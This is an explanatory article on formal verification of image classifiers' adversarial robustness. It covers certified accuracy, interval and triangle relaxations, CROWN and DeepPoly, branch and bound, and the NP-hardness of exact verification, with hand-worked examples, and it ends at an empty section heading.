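# Why formal verifiers prove robustness for few inputs of a neural network, and how training changes that

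## What is being proved, and how the proved share of inputs is counted

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a chosen set, not just on the inputs someone tested. The most studied requirement is robustness, which means that small changes to an input should not change the network's answer. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, explains why the target is so modest. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly, so nobody can prove that a network does it, but we can define exactly what it means for the answer to stay the same when the pixels change slightly.

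A verifier is a program that looks for proofs of robustness. On image classifiers trained in the ordinary way, it usually finds them for only a small share of the images, though many of the rest withstand every attack anyone has tried on them. Training the classifier differently can greatly increase the proved share, but it tends to reduce accuracy.

### The margin and the region

A classifier takes a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel in each colour) and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In between lie layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z). A negative sum becomes zero and the neuron is off; a positive sum passes unchanged and the neuron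 is on. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define such a network layer by layer. With n layers of weights it comes to

z₂ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), z₃ = ReLU(W₂z₂ + b₂), …, f(x) = Wₙzₙ + bₙ

where the matrices W and the vectors b hold what the network has learned. Without the ReLUs the whole chain would collapse into a single matrix multiplication and verification would be easy. The on-off switching makes it hard.

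The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a photograph of a ship gets 4.1 for "ship", 2.6 for "aeroplane" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.5. A positive margin means a correct answer. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that makes the margin negative. Such inputs are easy to find on ordinary networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a digit classifier whose accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step attack.

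A proof needs an exact definition of "slightly". The usual choice is the ℓ∞ region of radius ε, in which all pixel values may change at once, each independently by up to ε in either direction. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A radius of 2/255 therefore allows a change of two brightness steps per value, and 8/255 allows eight, about 3% of the full range. For practically the same radius, Mądry and colleagues write 8, while Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write 0.031. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also cut the region off at the ends of the scale, since pixels cannot take values outside it.

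A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value may change by up to two brightness steps (a radius of 2/255), most can take five whole-number settings, which gives roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰ different images. That is too many to test one at a time, and a verifier's proof also covers all the fractional values in between. Robustness stops being a meaningful goal when the radius is too large. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the scale can turn any image into a uniform grey.

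Write t for the true class of an input x, and x′ for any point of the region around x. Then

margin(x′) = fₜ(x′) − max fₖ(x′), over all classes k other than t

and the network is robust at x with radius ε exactly when

min margin(x′) > 0, over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard definition. The property is local, meaning that it concerns one image and its surroundings, so a proof for one image of a ship does not establish robustness for another. Because x belongs to the region, a network that misclassifies x cannot be robust there.

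Most experiments use three collections of images and one network:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, usually with ε = 0.1 or 0.3. These radii are large, but the digits are nearly black and white to begin with.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with ε = 2/255 or 8/255.
- TinyImageNet: colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, with ε = 1/255.
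- CNN-7: a seven-layer convolutional network, meaning that it slides small sets of weights across the image instead of connecting every pixel to every neuron.

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) already used all four, and CNN-7 still supplies hard problems for the field's yearly contest (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). With ordinary training, CNN-7 correctly classifies 99.5% of MNIST, 91.3% of CIFAR-10 and 48.0% of TinyImageNet, according to *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024). Proving 28% on TinyImageNet is therefore a better result than it looks, since ordinary training gets only 48.0% right there.

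### What an attack can and cannot show

The cheapest way to learn something about the minimum margin is to try to push it below zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts from a random point in the region and repeats one step:

new x′ = clip( x′ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x′) )

The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The attack moves every value by a small amount α in that direction, and "clip" pulls any value that has left the region back into it. After tens of steps, the attack checks the prediction. If the prediction is still correct, the attack can start again from another random point.

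When PGD succeeds, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on the altered image, but very little can be concluded when it fails. Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network, which they had trained to resist attacks, at ε = 0.3. The network still classified 93.2% of the test images correctly under an attack with 40 steps and a single start, but 89.3% under one with 100 steps and 20 restarts. They also ran the attack from 100,000 starting points on individual images and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly. They concluded that gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

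Later work supported this concession. Tjeng and colleagues had an exact solver that could decide, for some small MNIST networks, whether each test image had a counterexample. On one network at ε = 0.1, PGD gave an error of 4.11%, close to the exact figure of 4.38%. On another at ε = 0.4, it gave 39.22% when the exact figure was 48.98%, so it had missed counterexamples for nearly a tenth of the test set. Some networks also defeat gradient attacks because their gradients are useless for finding counterexamples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine published defences that appeared to work, found that seven depended on this effect, and broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

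### Sound and complete

A verifier typically computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the input is robust against every possible attack in the region. If it is negative, the true minimum margin may also be negative, or it may be positive and the bound too loose to show it. For example, the true minimum could be 0.4 when the bound is −0.7.

A verifier is sound if it never calls a non-robust input robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides for every input whether it is robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, says that soundness rules out missed violations and completeness rules out false alarms. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so every known method can take impractically long in the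 worst cases. In practice, everyone therefore sets a time limit, and Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier then behaves like an incomplete one. It still has the advantage that it can decide more inputs if given more time.

Soundness is a property of a verifier's mathematics, but the code that runs it uses rounded numbers, so a reported proof can be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that such an error goes unnoticed if no attack finds a counterexample. To get around this, Troxell and colleagues built networks whose robustness they could prove on paper, and found rounding problems and a programming error in popular verifiers. At the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that Ladner and colleagues list as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result and solved 3,164 problems. Proofs from the leading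 tools therefore deserve a good deal of trust, but not quite as much as proofs in mathematics.

### Four groups of inputs

Run a network, an attack and a verifier over a test set, and every image ends up in exactly one of four groups:

- misclassified: the network gets the unaltered image wrong;
- broken: the network gets it right, but the attack or the verifier has found a counterexample within the radius;
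- proved: the network gets it right and the verifier has proved it robust;
- undecided: the network gets it right, and there is neither a proof nor a counterexample within the method and time allowed.

Call the sizes M, B, P and U, and their total N. Certified accuracy is P/N. Attack accuracy, the share that is correctly classified and unbroken, is (P + U)/N. The quantity one would really like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of all images at which the network is in fact robust. Soundness guarantees that every proved image belongs in that share. A misclassified or broken image cannot. Some unknown number R of the undecided images belong there too, anywhere from none to all U of them. The true robust accuracy is therefore (P + R)/N, and since R lies between 0 and U,

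certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives the same lower and upper limits on the robust share of inputs. The gap between them is the undecided share, U/N. It narrows only when new proofs raise the lower limit or new counterexamples reduce the upper one.

Terms vary between papers. Tjeng and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" to mean the true robust accuracy. Mao and colleagues define it in much the same way, but the number they report under that name is the share of inputs still classified correctly under their attacks, which is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Many papers report errors instead of accuracies, and certified error is one minus certified accuracy.

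### Why one number is not enough

Take two invented networks, each run on 100 test images.

| | Misclassified | Broken | Proved | Undecided | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy | Proved share of unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 10 | 20 | 14 | 56 | 14% | 70% | 20% |
| Network B | 10 | 70 | 14 | 6 | 14% | 20% | 70% |

Certified accuracy alone doesn't distinguish A from B, since both score 14%. B's score is low because the network isn't robust. Attacks have broken 70 images, and no verifier can raise its certified accuracy above 20%. Most of A's loss comes from undecided images, and the cause is unclear. A may be robust on all 56 of them, with a verifier too conservative or too slow to prove it. Or the attack may have been weak, and many of the 56 may have counterexamples that nobody has found.

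The last column divides certified accuracy by attack accuracy, giving the share of unbroken images that the verifier proved robust. It is the natural figure for judging a verifier on a given network, but it is misleading as a measure of the network's robustness, since B scores 70% and is hardly robust. It also depends on the attack. If a stronger attack broke another 20 of A's undecided images, A's attack accuracy would fall to 50% and its proved share of unbroken images would rise from 20% to 28%, even though the verifier had proved no more images robust.

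Real networks can have a wider gap than A does between attack accuracy and certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues report an MNIST network, trained on attacked images, with an attack accuracy of 98.97% at ε = 0.1 and a certified accuracy of roughly zero. The certified figure comes from the first ten images, and the verifier could not prove robustness for any of them within 1,000 seconds per image. Ten images are weak evidence for an exact figure, since a verifier able to prove one image in ten would fail on all ten about a third of the time, but the gap is clearly large.

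Changing only the verifier can greatly change the share of inputs proved robust. On one MNIST network where at most 48% of the images could be certified, Maleki and Adibi certified 22% with a computationally intensive method that sometimes failed to finish. When they ran a less intensive method first and used the intensive one only on the remaining images, they certified 36% in less than half the time.

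Certified accuracy does not always show which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for a CNN-7 and a wider copy of it, both trained with verification in mind, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255. For the standard network, 66.04% of images were certified and 6.58% timed out; for the wide one, 60.28% were certified and 14.33% timed out. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but either network could be more robust, because the images that timed out may be robust too. True robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one.

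## Bounding a network's output, worked by hand

The fastest verifiers compute their lower bound on the margin without searching for the worst input in the region. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to do the whole calculation by hand:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

m = 2.5 − a₁ − a₂

Here m is the margin, which is 2.5 at the original input, x₁ = x₂ = 0. x₁ and x₂ may each change by up to ε, so both lie in [−ε, ε]. Singh, Gehr and colleagues use the same two hidden neurons to introduce their verifier, DeepPoly, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019).

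The margin is smallest where a₁ + a₂ is largest. When both neurons are on, their outputs sum to (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2ε. When only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, also at most 2ε. When both are off, the sum is zero. The true minimum is therefore 2.5 − 2ε. At ε = 1 the minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust, and it stays robust for every radius below 1.25.

This argument treats each on-off pattern of the neurons separately. Two neurons have at most four patterns, but a thousand can have about 10³⁰¹, so a fast verifier cannot list them all.

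### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries one lower and one upper limit for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

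where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. The signs do not matter for the radius because every input can move in either direction, so a weight of −1 widens the result as much as a weight of +1. For the ReLU it is easier to use the ends of the interval, l and u. ReLU never decreases, so the new ends are

l′ = max(0, l) and u′ = max(0, u).

In the example at ε = 1, the calculation has three steps.

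| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| z₁ and z₂ | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] |
| a₁ and a₂ | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| m | 0.5 | 2 | [−1.5, 2.5] |

For radius ε, IBP's lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 4ε, which is positive only when ε is below 0.625. At ε = 1 the bound is −1.5, so IBP fails to prove the input robust, even though it is.

Every interval in the table is exact except the last. Each hidden neuron can reach 2, but they can't both do so at once, because a₁ = 2 requires x₁ = x₂ = 1, while a₂ = 2 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. IBP gets −1.5 by setting both neurons to 2. Albarghouthi gives an extreme case of the same error, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1], because it treats the two terms as unrelated.

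Gowal and colleagues recover part of this loss at the end of the network by subtracting the formulas for the class scores and bounding the difference, rather than bounding each score and then subtracting. Suppose that in the example the correct class scores 2.5 + a₁ and the only other class scores 2a₁ + a₂, which gives the same margin m. At ε = 1 the correct score is at least 2.5 and the other is at most 6, so bounding them separately gives a lower bound of −3.5 on the margin. Subtracting first cancels one a₁ and raises the bound to −1.5.

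According to Gowal and colleagues, IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, one for the centres and one for the radii. That is little enough to do at every training step, and Melis and colleagues report that the best certified training methods still rely on IBP.

### The triangle

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron's output depends on its input. For a stable neuron this is easy: the output is exactly z if the neuron is on throughout the region and exactly 0 if it is off. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, three inequalities hold:

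a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

They enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) when plotted with z across and a upwards. The ReLU's graph forms the two lower sides, and a straight line joining the graph's ends forms the upper side. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph, where convex means that the straight line between any two points in the shape stays inside it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit this relaxation to a 2017 paper by Ruediger Ehlers.

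In the example l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. Adding the lines for both neurons gives

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2ε = x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε

and the margin is at least 2.5 − 3ε. The input x₂ appears in z₁ with a plus sign and in z₂ with a minus sign, so it has dropped out. The bound is better than the interval bound by ε, and it proves robustness up to a radius of 0.833. At ε = 1 it is −0.5, which is still not enough.

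On a larger network, finding the lowest margin that the triangles allow means solving a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear inequalities. Standard software solves these reliably, but a verifier needs many of them. Each neuron's triangle depends on l and u, and finding their tightest values takes two more linear programs over all the earlier layers. Salman and colleagues solved these programs for every neuron in a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

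### Working backwards from the margin

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and DeepPoly avoid linear programs. Both methods keep just one upper and one lower line for each neuron and substitute these lines into the margin, starting from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
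2. Replace each output by a line in that neuron's input. For a lower bound on the margin, use the upper line where the weight is negative and the lower line where it is positive.
3. Replace each neuron's input by its formula in terms of the layer before, and collect terms. Opposite contributions cancel here.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain. The result has the form c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and its minimum over the region is its value at the original input minus ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

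In the example, both hidden neurons have a weight of −1, so both get the upper line:

m ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + ε) − (z₂/2 + ε) = 2.5 − 2ε − x₁

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = ε, where it equals 2.5 − 3ε. The linear program would give the same bound. In general, the backward method's bound is never tighter than the linear program's, because the method amounts to a quick, greedy way of solving the same relaxed problem, as Salman and colleagues show.

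It can do worse because it drops one of the triangle's two lower sides. Singh and colleagues explain that keeping both for every neuron is impractical because a sum of p neurons with positive weights would then have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds. So a verifier uses a single lower line αz, which is sound for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN and DeepPoly choose whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. They set α to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 if it is smaller.

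The slope had no effect on the margin bound above because both neurons used their upper lines. It matters if one weight changes sign, making the margin 2.5 + a₁ − a₂. The true minimum is then 2.5 − 2ε, which occurs when the first neuron is off and the second is at its highest. The lower line with slope 0 gives exactly this value, while slope 1 gives 2.5 − 3ε. Both slopes give the same area here because u = −l, and the published rules for CROWN and DeepPoly break the tie with slope 1 and slope 0, respectively.

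A poor slope can make the backward method looser than IBP. In the original example at ε = 1, the lower lines with slope 1 give 2.5 − 2x₁ as an upper bound on the margin, which can be as large as 4.5, while intervals give 2.5. The line with slope 1 allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces and the interval [0, 2] excludes. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

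Choosing the slope separately for each neuron lets CROWN prove larger radii than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two on a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN raised the average proven radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and the time per image from 9 to 17 seconds. Both radii are under half a brightness step, so CROWN still proved very little. The same procedure works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, provided that one straight line lies above the curve and another below it over the range [l, u].

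Singh and colleagues' worked example for DeepPoly shows the benefit in a deeper network. It feeds a₁ and a₂, at ε = 1, into a second hidden layer whose first neuron receives a₁ + a₂. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 4 for this sum, and working back to the inputs lowers it to 3. At the end of the network, subtracting the limits on the two scores gives a margin of at least −1, which is too low to prove robustness. Working backwards from the difference of the scores raises this to at least 1, which is enough.

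### What each method costs and proves

The backward method needs l and u for every unstable neuron before it can draw any lines, so it has to run once for each hidden layer as well as for the output. For L layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total work on the order of L²n³. Singh and colleagues give n²L per neuron, which comes to the same total over Ln neurons. IBP multiplies a vector by a matrix twice per layer, so its work is on the order of Ln². The backward method therefore takes roughly Ln times as much work, or about 7,000 times as much for seven layers of 1,024 neurons. It is still practical, since CROWN bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

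| Method | Lower bound on m | At ε = 1 | Largest provable radius | Work for L layers of n neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 2.5 − 2ε | 0.5 | 1.25 | exponential in the worst case |
| Triangles, by linear program | 2.5 − 3ε | −0.5 | 0.833 | two linear programs per neuron |
| Triangles, working backwards | 2.5 − 3ε | −0.5 | 0.833 | order of L²n³ |
| IBP | 2.5 − 4ε | −1.5 | 0.625 | order of Ln² |

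Each radius in the table is the value of ε at which the corresponding bound reaches zero. Here one division gives it, because l and u grow in proportion to ε. In most networks, some neurons become unstable as the region grows, and their lines change too. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the largest radius by trial and error, raising ε after a successful proof and lowering it after a failure.

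The verification result for this example depends on the radius. Below 0.625, every method proves the input robust. Between 0.625 and 0.833, IBP fails but the triangle relaxation succeeds. Between 0.833 and 1.25, the input is still robust, but neither fast method can prove it. No attack can succeed either, so the input would count as undecided. Above 1.25, there are real counterexamples, such as x₁ = ε with x₂ = 0.

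### Two separate losses

The gap between the interval bound and the truth is 2ε, and it has two causes of equal size.

The first ε comes from interval bounds missing the cancellation of x₂. When both neurons are on, raising x₂ increases one by as much as it decreases the other, so x₂ doesn't affect their sum. An interval records only the lowest and highest values a neuron can take, not how the neuron depends on each input. The sloping lines of the triangle keep that dependence, which recovers the first ε.

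The other ε remains because the triangles allow neuron values that cannot occur together. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons receive 1 and return 1, but the upper line allows any output up to 1.5. Each neuron can return 1.5 somewhere in the region, the first at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5. Both can return 1.5 at once only if x₁ = 1.5, which is outside the region. The relaxation still includes this pair of outputs because it draws each neuron's triangle separately, and the pair gives the margin of −0.5.

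At ε = 1, IBP allows every pair (a₁, a₂) in the square where both values lie between 0 and 2. The triangles cut off the corner where a₁ + a₂ is above 3. The pairs the network can actually produce are those with a₁ + a₂ no greater than 2, which fill half of the square.

Bounding several neurons jointly can tighten the result. In the example, adding the inequality a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2ε closes the gap completely. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes k-ReLU, a method that jointly bounds small groups of unstable neurons. On a fully connected network described as 9×200, it certified 506 regions, compared with 316 for a verifier that relaxed neurons one at a time. Choosing the groups is difficult because a layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has about half a million pairs, and every added inequality makes the linear programs larger.

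### Why the losses build up from layer to layer

In a network with several layers, the verifier computes each layer's bounds from the bounds of the layer before. If those earlier bounds are loose, it also has to account for values that the earlier layer can't produce.

The effect on intervals is easiest to see without ReLUs. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the exact radius of the output with the IBP radius for a chain of linear layers. The exact calculation multiplies all the weight matrices, then removes the minus signs from the product. IBP removes the minus signs from each matrix before multiplying, so positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel.

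Applying the example's first layer twice, by taking sums and differences of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, gives 2x₁ and 2x₂, each with a true radius of 2ε. IBP doubles the radius at each layer, so it gives 4ε. After ten such layers, the true radius is 32ε and the IBP radius is 1,024ε, so the intervals are 32 times too wide, though they were exact after one layer. For linear networks with random starting weights, Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius shrinks exponentially with depth and also shrinks as the layers get wider. Working backwards gives exact bounds in a purely linear network because it combines the matrices before taking absolute values.

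ReLUs make both methods lose precision. If m were the input of another ReLU neuron instead of the network's output, its true range at ε = 1 would be 0.5 to 2.5, so the neuron would always be on and pass m through unchanged. The triangle relaxation gives m a range of −0.5 to 2.5, so the verifier has to bound the neuron with a triangle, although a straight line would be exact. At m = 0.5, the neuron returns 0.5, but the triangle's upper line allows values up to 0.83. With the interval range of −1.5 to 2.5, the upper line would allow 1.25. Slack from the first layer therefore makes the verifier treat a stable neuron as unstable, which adds more slack for the layers after it.

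Loose limits also add error at neurons that really are unstable, because the triangle grows as the limits widen. At z = 0 the upper line is −ul/(u − l) above the true output. This gap is 0.5 when the limits are −1 and 1, and it doubles to 1 when they are −2 and 2. Salman and colleagues list the same sources of looseness: computing limits for each neuron in a layer separately, passing errors from earlier limits to later ones, and adding further error at each unstable neuron.

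Bounds computed jointly for a layer's neurons can still be loose in deeper networks. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, using another small network. Its first two neurons can return the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two pairs also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the pair (u₁, u₂). That expression is at least 1 for every pair the network can produce, but 0 at (1, 1). Even the best convex relaxation that works layer by layer therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less, although the true minimum is 1.

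Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that in other networks the error can be arbitrarily large, and that the same barrier applies to relaxations that cover any fixed number of layers at once. They also show that a verifier can get around the barrier by rewriting the network in an equivalent form with extra neurons, or by dividing the input region into parts and bounding each part separately. A verifier can also divide the problem by neuron, handling the "on" and "off" cases separately. The neuron is linear in each case, so it needs no triangle.

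## Searching for an exact answer, and why the time runs out

Splitting on neurons proves the two-neuron example from the last section robust at ε = 1, where the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of only −0.5. The verifier splits on neuron 1 first, then splits again wherever the bound is still too low.

| Part of the region | Margin there | Lower bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.5 − a₁ − a₂ | −0.5 | split on neuron 1 |
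| Neuron 1 off | 2.5 − a₂ | 0.5 | none, proved |
| Neuron 1 on | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ − a₂ | −0.5 | split on neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | none, proved |
| Both on | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | none, proved |

With neuron 1 off, the margin depends only on a₂, which is at most 2, so one bound proves this part. With neuron 1 on, the bound is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where neuron 2 can return 1 under the triangle but actually returns 0. Splitting on neuron 2 removes the triangle, and both resulting parts can be proved. The three parts cover the whole region, so the input is robust.

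This method is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unproved parts and computes a lower bound on the margin in each. It drops a part if the bound is positive. Otherwise it runs the network on the input where the bound is lowest. If that input is a counterexample, the search ends. If not, the verifier splits the part in two. Robustness is proved once the list is empty. At ε = 1.3, the part with neuron 1 off has a bound of −0.1, at x₁ = 1.3 and x₂ = −1.3. The network's actual margin there is also −0.1, so the search ends with a counterexample.

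The search always finishes in principle. Once it has fixed every unstable neuron as on or off, the network is linear on the remaining inputs, and a linear program finds the exact minimum there.

### How many cases there can be

U unstable neurons have up to 2ᵁ on-off patterns, and in the worst case the search has to check all of them. It checks far fewer when the bounds prove parts robust after only a few splits. A proof after d splits covers up to 2ᵁ⁻ᵈ patterns at once, as the proof for the part with neuron 1 off covered two of the four patterns above. When the bounds don't succeed early, faster hardware helps little, because splitting every part once more doubles the work. A machine a thousand times faster gets only about ten levels deeper in the same time.

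No known method avoids exponential time in every case, because a verifier that did so could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. To write the formula as a network, use one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes one neuron. The clause above becomes

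ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. But a network also accepts fractions, and setting every input to ½ would make every clause neuron zero. Two more neurons per variable prevent this by computing

½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x)

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Now let the margin be the sum of all these terms. Over the region where every input lies between 0 and 1 (radius ½ around the point with all inputs at ½), the margin is never negative, and it reaches zero only at a choice that satisfies the formula. The network is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no solution.

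Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) published a reduction of this kind in *Reluplex*, but the part of their network meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 also accepts ½. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. NP-complete problems are those whose solutions are quick to check and to which every other such problem can be translated. Here the solution is a counterexample, which can be found quickly from a correct on-off pattern because only a linear program is left to solve. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, and that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

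The yearly verification competition includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, half of which have a solution. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 problems in 2026, with about 100 seconds for each, although 100 variables can be assigned in about 10³⁰ ways. Two other tools found all 50 solutions but could not prove that any of the other 50 formulas lacked one, which is harder because the proof has to cover every case, while one input is enough to show that a solution exists.

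### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Early exact verifiers came from satisfiability solving, in which a program decides whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. For robustness, the conditions describe a counterexample: the input lies in the region, each layer's values are computed from the previous layer's, and the margin is not positive. If the conditions cannot all hold, the network is robust in that region.

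Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), asking whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. All values start at zero. Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5, which forces the first neuron to return 0.5 while its input is still zero. It repairs the mismatch by raising that input to 0.5, which also sets x to 0.5. The second neuron then receives −0.5 and correctly returns 0, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times.

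The main test was ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft with 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex split on about 10% of the neurons, tighter limits had often fixed all the others. For one property, Reluplex proved 41 networks correct with about 1.5 million splits in total, or roughly 37,000 per network, compared with the 10⁹⁰ patterns that 300 neurons allow. This still took 110 hours, and four more networks timed out.

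Proofs took much longer at larger radii, since a larger region leaves more neurons unstable. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, a robustness proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a switch s, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. For a neuron with input z between l and u, and output a, the conditions are

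a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ us, a ≤ z − l(1 − s), with s either 0 or 1.

If s = 0, the output must be zero and z cannot be positive. If s = 1, the output must equal z. If s may take any value from 0 to 1, the conditions describe exactly the triangle. In the example at z₁ = 0, setting s to ½ lets neuron 1 return 1, although its true output is 0. The solver starts from this relaxation and splits on switches, so it also does branch and bound.

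Stable neurons need no switch, so it helps to compute tight limits first. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals, then run linear programs only for neurons that the intervals don't show to be stable. They also drop any class that cannot get the highest score anywhere in the region. When they ignored the region around the image in computing the limits, the average number of search nodes (parts examined) on one network rose from 1.9 to 650.

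They ran the verifier on five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

| Network and training | ReLU neurons | Unstable, on average | Mean time per image | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 0% |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.00% |
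| Two layers of 200, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 0% |
| One layer of 500, certified training with another relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.45% |

The total number of neurons does not predict the verification time well. The two small convolutional networks have the same layout, but the adversarially trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and takes almost 40 times as long. The number of unstable neurons does not fully explain the time either. The 500-neuron network has slightly fewer unstable neurons than the largest network but takes nearly seven times as long. The verifier could rule out an average of 6.9 of the nine wrong classes beforehand on the largest network, but none on the 500-neuron network.

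The search here is also typically far shorter than the worst case. The small convolutional network with certified training has 121 unstable neurons, enough for about 10³⁶ patterns, yet the solver examined 1.9 nodes per image on average and settled at least half the images without any search. Tjeng and colleagues also verified a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLU neurons at ε = 8/255, and only 0.31% of images reached the time limit. That network misclassified 73% of the images even without perturbation, so its certified accuracy was only about 22%.

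### Many parts at once

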